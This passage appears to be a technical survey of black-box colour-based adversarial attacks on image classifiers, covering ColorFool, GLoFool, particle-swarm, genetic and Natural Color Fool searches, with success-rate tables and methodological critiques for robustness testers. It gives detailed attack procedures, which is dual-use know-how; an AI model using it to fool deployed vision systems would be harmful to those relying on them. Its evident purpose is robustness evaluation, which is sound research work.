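Neither shifting the hue nor multiplying the saturation can change a black-and-white photograph, so every trial returns the same picture and the model appears robust. Aydin and colleagues exclude pictures that score below 15 on a measure of colourfulness, because their attack changes only colour. This removed 1,467 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and 97 of 1,000 from another dataset. If an attack succeeded on 90% of the colourful CIFAR-10 pictures and none of the others, its overall success rate would be 77%. A tester can report either figure as long as they state which pictures it covers.

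### Constant value is not constant brightness

Pure yellow and pure blue both have the maximum value of 1, but their relative luminance, the weighted sum Y from the Lab conversion, is about 0.93 for yellow and 0.07 for blue. Half a turn of hue changes one into the other, so the region's luminance changes by a factor of 13 while value, the attack's measure of brightness, stays the same.

A hue shift alone can make shapes disappear. Rotating the hue by half a turn makes blue letters on a white sign yellow, with almost the same luminance as the white around them. If the classifier then misses the letters, a person might miss them too. Aydin and colleagues keep luminance fixed because people notice distortions in it more than distortions in colour, which image and video compression also exploits.

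Fixing luminance would restrict the attack considerably, since a screen can't show a vivid blue as light as pure yellow. Yellow's luminance is 0.93, and a blue that light is nearly white. A tester who keeps the original attack can still check what caused each success by converting the original and shifted pictures to greyscale and querying the model with both. If the model recognises the grey original but not the grey shifted picture, the change in luminance was enough to fool it.

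### Equal hue steps do not look equally large

A 10-degree hue shift can be invisible or obvious, depending on the starting hue. For fully saturated colours with a value of 1, shifting from 110 to 120 degrees changes one green into another, with a CIEDE2000 difference of about 0.6. Shifting from 40 to 50 degrees changes amber into golden yellow, with a difference of about 15. A 10-degree limit therefore allows a much more visible change in a picture of a lion than in one of a lawn.

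Sensitivity also varies with chroma, a colour's distance from grey. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) reports that people need a larger difference to tell vivid colours apart than dull ones. The same distance in Lab is therefore easier to see in a muted picture, which is one reason to prefer CIEDE2000 to the straight-line formula.

### Reporting success against the limit

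A success rate at one limit is hard to compare with a rate at another. A curve avoids this by showing the success rate at every limit up to the largest one tested. For a search over two numbers, the simplest way to get it is a fixed grid:

1. Choose the grid, for example 36 hue angles in steps of 10 degrees and seven saturation factors from 0.7 to 1.3. Leaving out the original picture, this takes 251 queries per picture.
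2. Query every correctly classified picture at every point, and save the labels.
3. For each picture, find the smallest limit that includes a wrong label.
4. At each limit, plot the share of these pictures that the attack has fooled so far.

Researchers can use the saved labels to plot separate curves of attack success against the hue angle with saturation unchanged, the saturation limit with every hue allowed, and the colour difference.

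Hsiung and colleagues argue against grid search because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of kinds of change. When they combined five kinds, their gradient search did better with less computation. A black-box search over hue and saturation has no access to gradients, but it involves only two kinds of change, so a grid is still practical.

*The Shape of Events* (2026) plots the accuracy of nine models at ten hue angles, 36 degrees apart. The plot shows which angles lower accuracy, but it doesn't measure the success rate of an attacker who can choose a different angle for each picture. If each of the nine shifted angles fools a model on 5% of the pictures it originally classified correctly, an attacker who tries all nine could succeed on between 5% and 45% of them, depending on how much the sets of fooled pictures overlap.

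A grid search gives only a lower bound on the success rate. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that even a million evenly spaced settings leave gaps in which a model could fail. They instead compute a certificate for each picture, a shift size below which they can prove that the label never changes. This requires access to the network, so a black-box tester can't do it. A developer could plot both results for hue. At each limit, the share of pictures that the grid search fools is a lower bound on the true success rate, and the share without a certificate up to that limit is an upper bound.

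## Changing colours region by region

When one colour shift is applied to the whole image, the region that can change least without looking wrong limits the shift for every other region. Suppose a photograph shows a person standing on a lawn in front of a painted wall. Skin has a hue of around 20 degrees and grass around 110. A hue shift of 150 degrees turns the skin bluish green (170) and the grass bluish purple (260), and both changes would be obvious. A shift of 10 degrees might leave both plausible, but it also barely changes the wall, which could have been almost any colour.

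Two label-only attacks get round this by dividing the picture into regions and recolouring them separately. ColorFool, by Shamsabadi and colleagues, takes account of what each region shows. GLoFool, by Agarla and Cavallaro, ignores this content and relies on changes that start small. Both use a segmentation model, a network that assigns pixels to regions. The model runs on the attacker's own computer, so dividing the picture uses no queries.

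### How ColorFool treats people, plants, water and sky

ColorFool's segmentation model distinguishes 150 kinds of region, which it learned from ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes. Shamsabadi and colleagues single out four categories in which an odd colour would catch a viewer's eye: people, vegetation, water and sky. Everything else, such as walls, curtains and cars, can take any colour. One trial goes as follows:

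1. Convert the original picture to Lab.
2. Leave the people as they are.
3. For vegetation, water and sky, draw a random offset Δa for the green-red axis and Δb for the blue-yellow axis, from ranges that depend on the region's present colours.
4. Draw one more pair of offsets, from −127 to 128 on each axis, for the rest of the picture.
5. At trial n of a planned N, add (n/N)Δa to each a value and (n/N)Δb to each b value. Keep L unchanged.
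6. Convert back to RGB and query the model. Stop if the label has changed.

The factor n/N makes the early trials mild, like the growing saturation interval of the HSV random-shift attack.

The rest of the picture shares one pair of offsets, so a frog and the log it sits on shift together. Because a frog belongs to none of the four categories, ColorFool can still turn it violet, but the grass around it now stays green.

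When the subject is a person, ColorFool leaves the person unchanged and recolours the surroundings. In one published example, it recolours the room and the classifier's label changes from "suit" to "racket".

The mistake is real, but it comes from the surroundings, so it is weak evidence of how the model recognises suits. A tester can find out which region matters by restoring the original colours one region at a time and querying the model after each change.

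### The vegetation rule in numbers

For vegetation, the ranges are

- Δa from −128 − (lowest a in the region) to −(highest a)
- Δb from −(lowest b) to 127 − (highest b)

If a lawn has a values from −40 to −5 and b values from 10 to 50, Δa can range from −88 to 5 and Δb from −10 to 77. The largest Δa moves the least green pixel from −5 to 0, and the smallest Δb moves the least yellow one from 10 to 0, so no pixel can cross to the red or blue side. At trial 100 of 1,000, the offsets are a tenth as large, so a changes by −8.8 to 0.5 and b by −1 to 7.7.

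The rule keeps the lawn green or yellow, but some of the colours it allows do not look natural. By the last trial, the average offset is −41.5 in a and 33.5 in b. This shifts a typical lawn pixel from a = −22 and b = 30 to about −64 and 64, which at medium lightness is roughly the most vivid green a screen can show. The largest offset is a ΔE76 of 117, more than the difference of about 100 between the orange-brown pixel and its green replacement.

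Shamsabadi and colleagues base the ranges on the colours that people recommend for objects in greyscale pictures, but the formula restricts only the signs of a and b, so it allows fluorescent grass and rules out red autumn leaves and lavender. Yuan and colleagues object that the choice of categories also depends on the inventors' intuition, which varies from person to person.

The rule for water and sky keeps both a and b at or below zero, between green and blue. This works badly for a sunset. If the sky has a values from 10 to 30 and b values from 20 to 50, Δa must be −30 or lower and Δb −50 or lower. Every trial therefore pushes the orange sky towards blue-green.

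A single stray pixel can have a similar effect, because the ranges depend on the region's extreme values. If the segmentation model includes one red poppy with an a value of 30 in the lawn, the upper end of Δa drops from 5 to −30, and the search can no longer try mild changes late in the run. Using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the extremes would avoid this.

### What the region limits cost

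Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested ColorFool without its region limits on 3,000 ImageNet pictures, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and 3,000 pictures of places. The table shows the share of all pictures, including those the model misclassified before the attack, for which the attack changed the model's label.

| Pictures and classifier | HSV random-shift attack | ColorFool without limits | ColorFool |
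|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 88.9% | 94.8% | 91.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 93.1% | 95.4% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 95.6% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 89.8% | 95.4% | 97.1% |
| Places, ResNet-50 | 93.6% | 96.3% | 95.9% |
| Places, ResNet-18 | 95.4% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The limits never lower the success rate by more than 3.1 percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 it rises slightly. Although limits can't help an exhaustive search, they can affect which colour changes a random search tries. A segmentation model trained on full-size scenes may also not work well on pictures 32 pixels wide.

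The small drop in success rate makes sense if changing the unprotected part of a picture is usually enough to fool the model. It may not be enough when a picture is nearly all sky and grass, and an average over thousands of pictures would hide the difference. Reporting the success rate separately for mostly protected pictures would show whether there is one.

ColorFool's pictures fool a second model less often than those from the HSV random-shift attack. Of the ImageNet pictures made against ResNet-50, 34.8% from ColorFool also changed ResNet-18's label, compared with 54.0% from the HSV attack. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute the difference to the HSV attack's large changes across the whole picture, including the sensitive regions. But ColorFool without limits can recolour those regions too, and it reached only 36.2%. A likelier reason seems to be that ColorFool starts with faint changes,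 gradually increases them and stops at the first that works, while the HSV attack may shift the hue halfway round the colour circle on its first trial.

Yuan and colleagues found the same order when they altered pictures to fool ResNet-18 and tested them on eight other classifiers. The HSV attack transferred better to all eight. On DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, the error rate was 22.2% on the HSV attack's pictures and 9.2% on ColorFool's. DeiT-S already mislabelled 5.8% of the unaltered pictures, so ColorFool added only 3.4 percentage points.

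### GLoFool's filters and growing discs

In each iteration, GLoFool first applies six photo filters to the whole original picture in random order: contrast, saturation, a tone curve, sharpening, vibrance (which mainly affects dull colours) and sepia. It chooses their strength at random, within limits. It then shifts the colours of each region separately.

The regions come from Segment Anything, a model that outlines parts of a picture without naming them. For each region, GLoFool draws a direction θ and a distance r, and adds

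Δa = r cos θ and Δb = r sin θ.

The distance can't exceed the radius of a disc that grows with each iteration. At iteration n of 1,500, the radius is

d = cn/1,500,

where c is 64 in the version designed for picture quality (GLoFool-Q) and 128 in the version designed for transfer (GLoFool-T). At iteration 300, d is 12.8 in GLoFool-Q and 25.6 in GLoFool-T. GLoFool-T also uses stronger filters, and it continues past the first two pictures that fool the model and returns the third.

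Because r is equally likely to take any value up to d, half the offsets fall within d/2 of the disc's centre, a region that covers only a quarter of its area. The draws are therefore weighted towards small changes, even late in the search.

GLoFool has no rule limiting how it recolours people or plants. A face can still turn green if the search runs long enough, and the only protection is that the model may misclassify the image first, which ends the search.

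The attack also changes more than colour. Its contrast, tone-curve and sharpening filters alter brightness or fine detail, and the region step then keeps lightness fixed at the level the filters left it. A success may therefore have little to do with colour. Removing those three filters or running the region step by itself would test colour alone.

### GLoFool against ColorFool and random hue shifts

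Agarla and Cavallaro tested the attacks on the ImageNet-compatible dataset, a set of 1,000 pictures used in many studies of transfer. Their four classifiers were two older networks, ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, and two stronger ones, ConvNeXt-L and the vision transformer DeiT-B. The success rate is again the share of all 1,000 pictures for which the attack changed the model's original label.

| Classifier | HSV random-shift attack | ColorFool | GLoFool-Q | GLoFool-T |
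|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.3% | 93.0% | 93.6% | 99.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 74.9% | 82.3% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| DeiT-B | 73.3% | 75.8% | 79.6% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 48.7% | 50.7% | 64.2% | 90.6% |

ConvNeXt-L would look fairly robust in a test that used only the two older attacks, yet GLoFool-T fools it on nine in ten images. Part of the difference may come from the query budget, since GLoFool can run for 1,500 iterations and the HSV attack normally stops at 1,000. GLoFool's filters also contribute, because they make changes that the other attacks can't make.

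ColorFool's reported success rate varies a good deal between papers. *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) reports 60.2% on Inception-v3, while Agarla and Cavallaro report 82.3% and Yuan and colleagues 84.1% with the same dataset. Zhao and colleagues allowed only 500 trials, which took 40 seconds per picture. Yuan and colleagues include the 19.2% of pictures that the model mislabels without any attack. A published ColorFool figure is therefore hard to use as a baseline unless the tester reruns the attack under the same conditions.

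### Transfer depends on the model attacked first

The next table compares how well the attacks transfer, using the average rate at which pictures made against one classifier fool the other three. It includes the gradient-based Natural Color Fool.

| Made against | HSV random-shift attack | ColorFool | GLoFool-T | Natural Color Fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.4% | 8.7% | 19.6% | 31.7% |
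| Inception-v3 | 26.8% | 14.9% | 25.8% | 31.9% |
| DeiT-B | 31.9% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 42.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 36.7% | 36.7% | 56.7% | 44.7% |

Pictures that GLoFool-T makes to fool the two older networks transfer to other models no better than random hue shifts. It does better only when the first target is a strong model, probably because the disc that limits its colour offsets grows as the attack runs. GLoFool-T needs 131 iterations on average to produce its picture for ResNet-18, by which point region offsets can be at most about 11. It needs 457 for ConvNeXt-L, by which point they can reach 39. Fooling the stronger model takes larger changes, which then also fool other models.

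A tester who cannot query the target should therefore make GLoFool pictures against the strongest model available. Even then, most of the pictures may fail on a strong target. Only 15.7% of those made against DeiT-B fooled ConvNeXt-L.

Agarla and Cavallaro also passed the attacked pictures through filters that some defences use to remove adversarial noise. After one of these, JPEG compression at quality 75, 50.6% of GLoFool-T's pictures still fooled ConvNeXt-L, compared with 59.5% for the HSV attack and 52.1% for ColorFool. These seem to be shares of the pictures that had fooled the model before compression, because the HSV attack's figure is higher than its original success rate of 48.7%. On that reading, GLoFool-T still fools the model on the most pictures, but compression undoes a larger share of its successes. Testers should save attacked pictures in a lossless format such as PNG, because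 compression may undo some of the results.

### What the filters and the regions each contribute

To separate GLoFool-T's two steps, Agarla and Cavallaro ran its filters alone, its region shifts alone, and both together. They stopped each search at the first success. The figures in brackets are the mean number of iterations for pictures on which the attack succeeded.

| Classifier | Filters only | Regions only | Both |
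|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89.5% (56) | 93.8% (358) | 99.6% (82) |
| Inception-v3 | 80.0% (78) | 87.5% (346) | 98.2% (119) |
| DeiT-B | 56.6% (153) | 86.8% (508) | 98.0% (222) |
| ConvNeXt-L | 37.2% (203) | 58.1% (632) | 90.6% (320) |

Region shifts succeed on more pictures than filters do, but take much longer because their disc starts with almost no width, while filters work at full strength from the start. On ConvNeXt-L, the combination succeeds on 90.6% of pictures, probably more than the two attacks would reach separately. If the pictures that each attack fools were unrelated, at least one of the two would work on about 74%. The difference suggests that a filter often brings the model close to a mistake and a region shift then causes it.

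The mean iteration counts are hard to compare because they cover only successful attacks, and each failure uses all 1,500 iterations. On ConvNeXt-L, filters alone average 203 iterations against 320 for the combination, but they fool only 37.2% of pictures, presumably the easy ones. With GLoFool-T's full settings, which include waiting for a third success, successful pictures take 457 iterations on average. Including failures raises the average to about 555 queries per picture.

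The number of regions hardly affects the attack's success rate. Agarla and Cavallaro varied a threshold in the segmentation model to produce an average of 18, 26, 35, 44 or 52 regions per image, and success on ConvNeXt-L stayed between 90.6% and 91.8%. Extra regions give the search more combinations to try, but they also add boundaries where the colour can change abruptly.

### Segmentation errors and visible seams

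If the segmentation model misses a person, ColorFool treats the face as part of the background and can turn the skin green. If the model labels a green car as vegetation, the attack can't change it to red or blue, and the classifier may look more robust than it is.

Zhao and colleagues inspected ColorFool's pictures by eye and found segmentation artefacts, as well as unrealistic colours on objects outside the four categories. Baia (2023) also warns that the naturalness of pictures from such methods depends heavily on the segmentation network. The network appears to affect success rates less. When Yuan and colleagues tried three segmentation models in Natural Color Fool, the success rate on each of seven classifiers varied by 3.0 to 6.1 percentage points, and no model was best on all seven.

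Even a nearly correct outline can leave a seam. Each pixel is assigned to one region, but a pixel at the edge of someone's hair often mixes hair and background. If the background turns from grey to orange and the edge pixels stay grey, a thin halo remains around the head. If the segmentation model makes a larger error, such as finding only half of a lawn, a hard line appears between green grass and purple grass.

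Such a line is a new shape, and the classifier might be reacting to it rather than to the colours on either side. One check is to blur the edges of the regions, so that the offset fades over several pixels, and query the model again. If the original label returns, the line probably contributed to the mistake.

### Lab colours that RGB cannot show

Both attacks choose colours in Lab, but the classifier receives RGB, and many Lab values have no RGB equivalent. In ordinary RGB, a runs from about −86 to 98 and b from about −108 to 94, and the ranges are much narrower at most lightness levels. ColorFool's vegetation rule allows a to reach −128 and b to reach 127, which are both outside these ranges.

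When a colour falls outside the RGB range, the software has to replace it, usually by clipping each channel to the nearest permitted value. For example, an almost white wall might have L = 95 and a = b = 0. An offset of 60 in a and −60 in b would make it a vivid purple nearly as light as white. Converting that purple to RGB gives red 1.42, green 0.58 and blue 2.17 before gamma encoding. Clipping reduces red and blue to 1, and the wall turns pale pink, with L = 87, a = 28 and b = −19. The colour moves less than half the intended distance, and the lightness, which was meant to stay constant, falls by 8.

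Clipping can also weaken shading. A brighter patch of the same wall, at L = 100, ends at about 90 after the same offset. The lightness difference between the two patches falls from 5 to about 3, so faint texture on the wall becomes harder to see.

ColorFool's last step forces every pixel into the RGB range. GLoFool clips a and b to their own ranges, but the resulting colour can still lie outside RGB, so the conversion to RGB clips it again. In both attacks, the sampled offset can be much larger than the colour change in the final image. Colour differences should therefore be measured on the saved RGB file.

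A tester who wants to keep lightness constant can shrink each pixel's offset until the colour fits within RGB. The wall would then become a very pale purple at L = 95, because RGB has no vivid purple that light. Different pixels would need different reductions, so the colour would vary slightly within a region. The tester can also count the pixels that would clip and draw new offsets if too many would. This uses no queries, but it rules out most strong colours for very light and very dark regions.

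## Replacing random trials with guided search

ColorFool and GLoFool draw new random colours for every trial, regardless of how earlier trials turned out. A guided search uses the results so far to choose the next trial. This can save a great many queries when there are many colours to set, but it may save none for a single shift of the whole picture.

### When a search needs guidance

An attack that applies one hue shift and one saturation shift to the whole image can try every combination of 36 hue and 21 saturation settings in 756 queries. If it instead recolours thirty regions separately, each with its own hue and saturation, the same grid has 756³⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁸⁶. Even two options for each of the sixty settings would give more than 10¹⁸ combinations.

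Random search can still work in a space that large if enough of the combinations fool the model. GLoFool fools ConvNeXt-L on nine in ten pictures, which suggests that enough combinations often do. Guidance matters when the successful combinations are rare. Suppose the label changes only if ten regions each get a tint from the right third of their range. A random trial gets all ten right about once in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 attempts. If the model returns probabilities, and each correct tint slightly lowers the probability of the true class, the attacker can settle one region at a time, which takes about three tries per region, or roughly 30 queries in total. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can't do this, because the label stays the same until all ten tints are right.

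The simplest guided search makes a small random change to the colour, keeps it if the true class's probability falls, and undoes it otherwise. It can get stuck at a colour where no small change lowers that probability, even if a very different colour would fool the classifier. Moving many candidate colours at once reduces this risk.

### The particle-swarm attack

Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations*, a paper that an IEEE journal accepted in December 2024, use a particle swarm to search for one colour shift for the whole picture. Each candidate, or particle, consists of three numbers, which the attack adds to the three colour values of every pixel. In RGB, the particle (0.05, −0.02, 0.08) adds a little red, removes a little green and adds more blue. The attack needs score-based access, and it goes as follows:

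1. Place 200 particles at random, each with a random velocity.
2. Apply each particle's shift to the original picture, query the model, and record the probability of the true class.
3. Update the best position that each particle has reached so far, and the best position of the whole swarm.
4. Move every particle.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 20 rounds, then return the swarm's best shift.

The update rule for a particle with position p and velocity v is

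v ← 0.1v + 2r₁(own best − p) + 2r₂(swarm best − p)

p ← p + v,

where r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a particle's red shift is 0.02 and its velocity 0.01, its own best is 0.05 and the swarm's best is 0.08. With r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.25, the new velocity is 0.001 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.061, and the red shift becomes 0.081. The factors 2r₁ and 2r₂ average 1, so a particle that is already at its own best position lands, on average, close to the swarm's best. About half the time it overshoots, which makes the swarm explore both sides.

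Two hundred particles and 20 rounds give the stated budget of 4,000 queries. The published pseudocode also evaluates the starting positions, which would bring the total to 4,200.

Scoring shifts by how far they lower the true class's probability can rank a failed attack above a successful one. With a thousand classes, a shift that lowers this probability to 0.20 still fails if no other class exceeds 0.15, while a shift that leaves it at 0.45 succeeds if another class has 0.50. A tester can avoid losing such successes by saving every mislabelled picture during the search. Another option is to score the margin, the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, which is positive whenever the label is wrong. This needs no extra access, because the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities.

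### Three limits on how much the picture may change

Large shifts fool the model more easily but look less realistic, so Jiang and colleagues limit the search with three measures of similarity between the original and the shifted picture.

**Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR)** must be at least 20 decibels. For colour values from 0 to 1,

PSNR = −20 log₁₀(RMS),

where RMS is the root-mean-square change, the square root of the average squared change over all the numbers in the picture. A higher PSNR means a smaller change.

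**Structural similarity (SSIM)** must be at least 0.9. The software compares small windows of the two pictures, x and y, and averages the results. For each window,

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)),

where μ is a window's mean, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two windows. C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. Identical pictures score 1.

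**Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS)** must be at most 0.02. The software runs both pictures through a trained neural network and adds up weighted differences between the internal activations they produce. The weights come from human judgements of which distorted patches look most like the original. Despite its name, LPIPS measures distance, so identical pictures score 0. Jiang and colleagues give the limit as 0.06 in one sentence but 0.02 in their list of settings and their comparison of limits, so 0.06 is probably a mistake.

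The same colour shift lowers SSIM more in dark pictures than in bright ones. Adding 0.1 to every channel leaves the variances and the covariance unchanged, apart from clipping, so SSIM changes only because the means do. It falls to 0.98 in a window with a mean of 0.5, which is well within the limit, but to 0.80 in a dark window with a mean of 0.1.

### The PSNR limit is a norm limit

The PSNR limit used by Jiang and colleagues is equivalent to an L2 limit, although they present their colour shifts as an alternative to norm-bounded attacks and argue that such changes cannot simply be measured with a norm. If −20 log₁₀(RMS) is at least 20, the RMS is at most 0.1. The L2 norm is the RMS times the square root of the number of values, so the L2 norm for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is at most 0.1 × √150,528 = 38.8.

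This limit is loose by the standards of norm-bounded attacks, where the usual limit is 8/255. A uniform RGB shift can change all three channels by 0.1 (25.5/255) or one channel by 0.173 (about 44/255). But the limit is much too tight to allow a change as large as turning a frog violet. Rotating the hue of the orange-brown pixel from the earlier example by a third of a turn, which makes it green, changes its channels by an RMS of 0.43. If the rest of the picture were grey and stayed the same, an object of that colour could turn green only if it covered less than about 5% of the picture. The particle-swarm attack therefore tests whether a model withstands moderate tints, while the HSV random-shift attack also allows drastic ones.

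### Ranking shifts that break the limits

The search has to compare shifts that satisfy the limits with shifts that don't. Jiang and colleagues first compute how far each shift exceeds each limit:

- e₁ = max(0, 20 − PSNR)
- e₂ = max(0, 0.9 − SSIM)
- e₃ = max(0, LPIPS − 0.02)

The total penalty is P = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃, and the swarm tries to maximise

−(probability of the true class) − P.

Each measure's weight is its share of all the violations in the swarm. The printed formula therefore gives the largest weight to the measure with the largest numbers, which is the opposite of its stated aim of balancing measures with different scales. If the average violations are 4 decibels for PSNR and 0.1 each for SSIM and LPIPS, the weights are 0.95, 0.02 and 0.02, and PSNR accounts for 99.9% of a typical penalty. Dividing each violation by a typical value for its measure would work better.

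A separate rule decides which of two shifts is better:

- If both satisfy the limits, the one with the lower true-class probability wins.
- If only one satisfies them, it wins.
- If neither does, the one with the smaller penalty wins.

The model's answer never affects the rank of a shift that breaks the limits, so a tester can check the limits first and query only the shifts that satisfy them. The attack would then use fewer than its nominal 4,000 queries. The final shift can still break the limits if the swarm never found one that satisfies them, and pictures where this happens should count as failures.

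### Success by colour space and query budget

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 93.3% of pictures when it searched in HSV, 97.6% in RGB, and a high of 98.4% in LUV, a relative of Lab. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 93.1% in HSV and 96.5% in RGB. Jiang and colleagues do not say whether these rates exclude pictures that the model already misclassified, which make up about 10% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 29% of the ImageNet ones.

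All these versions can change brightness as well as colour. In RGB, the shift (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) only makes the picture lighter, and the HSV version shifts value, which the HSV random-shift attack keeps fixed. Changing brightness alone can be enough to fool a classifier, as the attack succeeded on 85.8% of pictures in MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits. To test colour alone, a tester could search over a and b in Lab and hold L fixed.

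With RGB shifts on CIFAR-10, success rose with the budget as follows:

| Particles × rounds | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 10 | 1,000 | 86.7% |
| 100 × 20 | 2,000 | 90.2% |
| 200 × 10 | 2,000 | 92.1% |
| 150 × 20 | 3,000 | 93.3% |
| 200 × 15 | 3,000 | 95.4% |
| 200 × 20 | 4,000 | 97.6% |
| 200 × 25 | 5,000 | 98.8% |
| 250 × 20 | 5,000 | 99.0% |

At each budget with two entries, the entry with more particles and fewer rounds did better. This suggests that trying many starting points matters more here than refining them over many rounds, as one would expect with only three numbers to set.

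When Jiang and colleagues tightened the limits to 24 decibels, 0.92 and 0.016, the attack's success rate in LUV on ImageNet fell from 95.3% to 85.8%. They changed all three limits together, so the experiment doesn't show which one restricts the search most.

### The random baseline probably had far fewer queries

Jiang and colleagues compare the swarm with an earlier genetic attack and with random choice:

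| Search | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 97.6% | 98.1% | 99.6% | 96.5% |
| Genetic | 90.2% | 93.7% | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| Random | 59.1% | 62.2% | 67.7% | 68.9% |

The paper gives no query count for the random baseline, so the gap between the swarm and random choice is weaker evidence for guidance than it appears. The paper describes the baseline's computation as negligible and leaves its running time blank. The swarm took 3.17 minutes on CIFAR-10, presumably per picture, and 4,000 random trials with the same checks would take nearly as long, so the baseline must have used far fewer queries, perhaps only one per picture.

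The paper also doesn't say whether the random shifts had to satisfy the limits. Ignoring clipping, the RGB shifts that meet the PSNR limit form a ball of radius 0.173. If a random search drew each channel's shift between −1 and 1, only about 0.3% of its draws, or 11 in 4,000, would fall inside that ball. A fair baseline would draw only from shifts that satisfy the limits.

A grid would be an even better comparison, because four thousand evenly spaced points inside the ball are only about 4.5/255 apart in each channel. With the swarm's budget, a tester could cover almost every distinguishable tint. The published results show that small tints fool these models, but they don't show that a swarm is needed to find them.

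### Genetic search for a film colour

*Adversarial Color Film* (Hu and Shi, 2022) introduced the genetic attack in the table. The attack imitates a translucent coloured film in front of a camera lens, and varies the film's red, green and blue values and its intensity. It encodes these four settings as 26 binary digits, or genes, with eight for each colour and two for the intensity, which has four levels. That gives about 67 million possible films.

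The search starts with a set of random films and queries the model with each. After every round, it replaces the worst tenth of the films, those that left the true class with the highest probabilities, with new random ones. It then exchanges genes between films with a probability of 0.7 and flips genes at random with a probability of 0.1. The search stops when the model first returns a wrong label. In a test of how fast the search converges, Hu and Shi used 100 films for 100 rounds, or up to 10,000 queries.

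The binary code makes small colour changes hard. A red value of 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so moving between these almost identical reds means flipping all eight genes. Mutating the colour values directly would avoid this.

The attack succeeded on 95.9% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. In separate tests with the intensity fixed, the success rate rose from 15.8% at 0.1 to 54.6% at 0.4 and 92.4% at 0.7. Under a blue film, the model labelled a mud turtle "jellyfish". Hu and Shi attribute this to the blue backgrounds of most jellyfish pictures in the training data.

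This attack differs from the particle-swarm attack in more than its search method. A film blends the picture with a colour, which lowers contrast, while a uniform shift largely preserves it. If the film blends in the usual way, a saturated primary colour at an intensity of 0.3, the lowest in Hu and Shi's example range, changes each channel of a mid-grey pixel by 0.15. That gives a PSNR of 16.5 decibels, which is below the 20-decibel limit. The difference of 2 to 7 percentage points in the table therefore doesn't show that swarms search better than genetic algorithms. Testing that would require running both on the same colour shifts, with the same limits and number of queries.

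### Searching over photo filters and camera settings

Baia, in *One-for-Many*, uses evolution to choose photo filters modelled on Instagram's. The attack has ten filters, and each has two settings: α for how strongly the result blends with the original, and β for the intensity of the effect. The filtered picture is

x′ = (1 − α)x + αβf(x),

where f is the filter. A genetic algorithm selects a sequence of three to six filters, and for each new sequence a smaller evolutionary search tunes α and β. With ten sequences over ten generations, and five sets of parameters over three generations in the inner search, the maximum is

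10 + 10 × (10 × 3 × 5 + 10) = 1,610 queries.

The attack uses only the classifier's predicted labels. A candidate colour shift scores 1 if it changes the label and 0 if not. Until one succeeds, all candidates score 0 and the algorithm has no basis for preferring any of them, so it is effectively a random search with a complicated way of generating candidates.

With six filters, Baia's attack changed the label of 95.6% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a ResNet-50, compared with 76.7% for ColorFool. On MobileNet, a small network for phones, ColorFool did slightly better, at 92.3% against 90.0%. With three filters, Baia's attack reached only 76.8% on ResNet-50 and 64.6% on MobileNet. The choice of filters seems to matter more than the evolutionary search. Some of the filters also change contrast and sharpness, so these results don't measure the effect of colour alone.

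Wei, Guo and Li search over brightness, contrast, sharpness and chroma in *Black-box adversarial attacks by manipulating image attributes* (2021). Their attack uses the model's probabilities, and it fooled the most vulnerable of the four networks they tested on 98.0% of ImageNet pictures, with an average of at most 300 queries per picture. They use norms to limit changes to the attribute settings rather than the pixels, so a small change in contrast can still alter nearly every pixel. Their 300 queries are an average, whereas Jiang and colleagues' 4,000 are a fixed budget, so the two figures don't show which search is more efficient.

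### Natural Color Fool uses gradients and real colour schemes

When the attacker cannot query the target at all, a substitute model can guide the search. Natural Color Fool, the transfer attack by Yuan and colleagues, combines a substitute's gradients with colours from real scenes. It first builds a library from the labelled scenes in ADE20K. For each of 150 kinds of object or surface, the library holds 20 typical colour distributions. The attack then works as follows:

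1. Segment the picture and choose a random colour distribution from the library for each kind of region.
2. Combine these into one target distribution, weighted by the area of each region.
3. Recolour the picture to match the target.
4. Repeat this for 50 random targets, and keep the one with the largest margin on the substitute model.
5. Refine the recolouring with 15 gradient steps on the substitute.
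6. Start again from step 1, ten times in all, and return the best result.

The recolouring in step 3 takes place in Lab and has the form

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ*,

where x is a pixel's colour, μ is the picture's mean colour and μ* is the target's. T is a 3 × 3 matrix that gives the picture's colours the same spread and correlations as the target's. With only one colour axis, T would just be the ratio of the two standard deviations. If a picture's b values have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, and the target has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, a pixel with b = 40 moves to 0.5 × 10 + 20 = 25. The gradient steps may change each entry of T by at most 0.2.

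Although the attack segments the picture, it applies the same T and μ* to every pixel. This avoids the visible seams that ColorFool can create at region boundaries, but it also prevents the attack from recolouring a wall without affecting the lawn next to it. The final transformation has just twelve numbers, nine in T and three in μ*.

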